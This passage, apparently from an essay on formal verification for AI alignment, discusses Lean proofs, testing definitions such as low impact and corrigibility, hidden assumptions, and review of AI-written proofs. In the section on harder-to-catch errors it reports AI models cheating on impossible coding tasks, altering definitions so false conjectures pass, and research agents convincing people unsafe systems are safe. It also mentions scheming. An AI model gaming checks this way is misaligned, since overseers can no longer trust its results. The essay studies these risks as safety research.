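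The best reply is that proofs can help people choose definitions. Abel's theorem told later mathematicians to stop looking for a formula that didn't exist, and a quick refutation can do the same for a bad definition. Suppose a researcher wants an agent to have little impact on the world, and proposes that an action is low-impact if it changes some measurement of the world by at most 1. The researcher then lists properties that the definition ought to have. Doing nothing should be low-impact, and so should two low-impact actions in a row. An AI system can prove the first property in a line and refute the second almost as quickly:

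```lean
def LowImpact (before after limit : ℝ) : Prop :=
  |after - before| ≤ limit

example : ¬ ∀ x y z : ℝ,
    LowImpact x y 1 → LowImpact y z 1 → LowImpact x z 1 := by
  intro h
  have := h 0 1 2 (by norm_num [LowImpact]) (by norm_num [LowImpact])
  norm_num [LowImpact] at this
```

The counterexample is a measurement that goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Steps that are each small enough can add up to a change that is too large, and an agent that takes a million of them could change almost anything. The researcher might respond by limiting the agent's total impact. But then an agent that reached the limit on Monday couldn't fix a burst pipe on Friday, so the new definition needs more tests.

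The problem with this definition is easy to see without AI. But a serious proposal might have several interacting parts and twenty properties to satisfy, and each change to the definition means testing all twenty again. People rarely had time for that when every test was a small research project. AI has already helped with something like this in work on natural latents, where Claude Opus 5 refuted a researcher's preferred version of the theorem and suggested another.

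In the made-up budget, choosing definitions took 40 days. Suppose the researchers tried eight candidates, spending one day writing each and four days working out how it behaved. If AI reduces those four days to half a day, the eight candidates take 12 days instead of 40. This saves 28 days, about three times as much as faster proving did, and the first project now takes 63 days.

That is a reason to use proof assistants earlier, while the definitions are still bad. But the benefit depends on somebody thinking of the right properties to test. AI systems can suggest some, and may well think of cases that people miss. They can't settle disagreements about the right answer, such as whether an agent is corrigible if it breaks its off switch to stop a thief from pressing it. Researchers can use Lean to prove which definitions give which answer, but they still have to choose between them.

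### If the assumptions are false

A proof assistant can check what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. Suppose a theorem assumes that a model trained only to predict text never behaves strategically. If this were suitably formalized, Lean could verify an argument that such models are safe. The theorem would be correct, but people who relied on it could still be badly wrong if the assumption were false. The machine-checked proof might even make things worse by making them more confident in the argument when only the assumption was in doubt.

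*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter about mathematical guarantees for AI, warns that investment in formal methods, especially Lean, doesn't improve AI security by default. Someone has to apply the new tools to real security and safety problems.

Still, assumptions are easier to argue about once they are written down. Researchers could make a table of proposed alignment methods and the assumptions each method's proof requires. They could then compare methods by how believable their assumptions are, and make progress by replacing broad assumptions with narrower ones that have some evidence behind them.

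Cheap proofs make such a table much more informative, because researchers can find out which assumptions a theorem needs. If a theorem has eight, they can delete one at a time and ask an AI system either to prove the theorem without it or to find a counterexample. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, testing all eight would cost a few thousand. Removing an unnecessary assumption leaves one less thing that could be false. A counterexample describes a situation in which the guarantee fails, and experimenters can then look for that situation in a real system. Some attempts will produce neither a proof nor a counterexample, leaving the question open.

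In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) wants authors to routinely publish which steps of a proof are weak, which are strong, and which hypotheses each lemma uses. A step is weak if it prevents the result from being stronger, and strong if other researchers could reuse it in a different setting. He thinks published mathematics already gets most of its value from the choice of problem and the structure of the reasoning, and that a Lean script alone conveys neither.

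This only partly answers the objection. An assumption can also be hidden in a definition, where deleting hypotheses won't expose it, and a proof can't establish that a company will train its model the way the theorem describes.

### If nobody understands the proofs

Tao worries about people solving problems for its own sake. He invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Solving a hard problem used to be a sign that mathematicians had also developed new techniques, trained students and understood something better. An AI system can solve the problem without any of that. In an October 2026 lecture reported by The Indian Express, he said that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful to mathematics. He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't their destination.

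Tao also fears that good problems will run out. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Alignment theory is especially exposed to this because it has few well-stated conjectures.

Tao considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a proof assistant has verified it. By that standard, the Lean proof about natural latents is incomplete. Tao's practical rule is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

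Alignment researchers can reasonably answer that their aims differ from those of mathematicians. If powerful AI might arrive within a few years, knowing that a claim is true can be valuable even if nobody has learned much from proving it. Wentworth and Lorell can use their theorem as a step in a larger argument without being able to explain why it holds, just as an engineer can use a table of integrals.

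The problem with this answer is that alignment theorems rarely fit real systems exactly. Resolution's founders say they want to draw confidence from guarantees whose hypotheses don't strictly hold. Someone who understands a proof can often see what happens when a hypothesis is slightly false, because they know which step uses it and how. Lean's check only establishes what follows if the hypotheses are true, so someone who relies on it alone can't see this.

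One way around this is to make the approximation part of the theorem. Researchers can assume that an error is at most ε, rather than zero, and bound how much worse the conclusion gets. The natural latents theorem already has this form, and AI systems could help produce many more like it. But a bound can't cover a kind of error that nobody thought to include, so understanding matters most for the theorems that people intend to rely on outside mathematics.

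### If the remaining errors are harder to catch

Irving himself co-wrote one of the strongest warnings about automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even without trying to deceive anyone. Jacob Pfau, another of the four authors, also helped found Resolution, whose launch post cites the paper as a reason to doubt that automation will work in time.

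The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if they can't. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what the theorem implies about a real AI system is fuzzy, and people may be systematically bad at it. If people train an agent to do such work by rewarding answers they approve of, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people tend not to notice. Later experiments eventually expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment, a mistaken judgement that a system is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error.

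Lean offers a substantial gain because it removes one of the problems the paper lists, which is AI systems writing convincing but false proofs.

The kernel blocks one way of cheating, but the pressure to get a result accepted remains. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 received impossible coding tasks and tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. An AI system asked to prove a false conjecture is in a similar position. It can't get a false proof past the kernel, but it may be able to change a definition so that the conjecture becomes true, as Claude Code has occasionally done. As proofs become more reliable, reviewers should therefore expect a larger share of the remaining errors to be in definitions and statements.

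Errors can also be connected. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong together is also 20%.

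Something similar happened when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. A sign error in one of them invalidated an argument and a construction that two others used, and OpenAI withdrew all three a day later. At the time, it had formalized about 42% of the main results. Lean would have rejected a faulty step like this in a formal proof.

Formalization helps reveal shared assumptions as well as shared mistakes in proofs. When ten theorems use the same named hypothesis or definition, a program can detect this by following the links between Lean files, which is much harder to do across ten papers in English. But the program can't find an assumption that researchers share but haven't written down. For example, all ten theorems might model an AI system as a single agent with fixed goals simply because everyone in the field does.

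### People write the statements, and AI writes the proofs

The Manifund proposal tries to account for these problems by having a person write the formal statements and AI systems write most of the proofs. For each result, the person would also write a short article in ordinary mathematical language, containing only the definitions and the theorem, so that readers could compare it with the Lean statement. Candidates for formalization include work by Wentworth and by Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, and older research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

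The same method could apply to results that AI systems claim to have found on their own. A person would ask the system to describe its theorem informally, write the formal statement by hand, and then ask for a proof of that statement. The proposal also includes bounties for anyone who proves a published statement, and a test of how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations. The test seems particularly worth doing because the scheme relies on people noticing when a statement is wrong, and no one knows how good they are at it.

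*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) uses a less laborious arrangement for research in economics and computation. A language model writes the Lean code, and people verify, with help from a language model, that the formal statements match the paper's claims. Reading a statement takes less time than writing one, but it makes mistakes easier to miss. This is how the researcher who extended the natural latents theorem to many variables overlooked the weak redundancy condition. Writing the condition from scratch would have required choosing between weak and strong redundancy. The extra time is probably worthwhile for the few statements that a safety argument depends on. It would be wasted on the hundreds of lemmas underneath them, because the kernel checks that those lemmas support the main theorem.

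The proposal was for $7,000 to $30,000 in funding, enough to support one person for two to six months. In July 2026 its Manifund page showed no bids, and nobody appears to have announced funding for it since. Resolution's grant is more than 5,000 times the proposal's maximum request. The grant includes a small budget for outside alignment research and shared infrastructure, and that budget could easily cover a public library of carefully written alignment statements.
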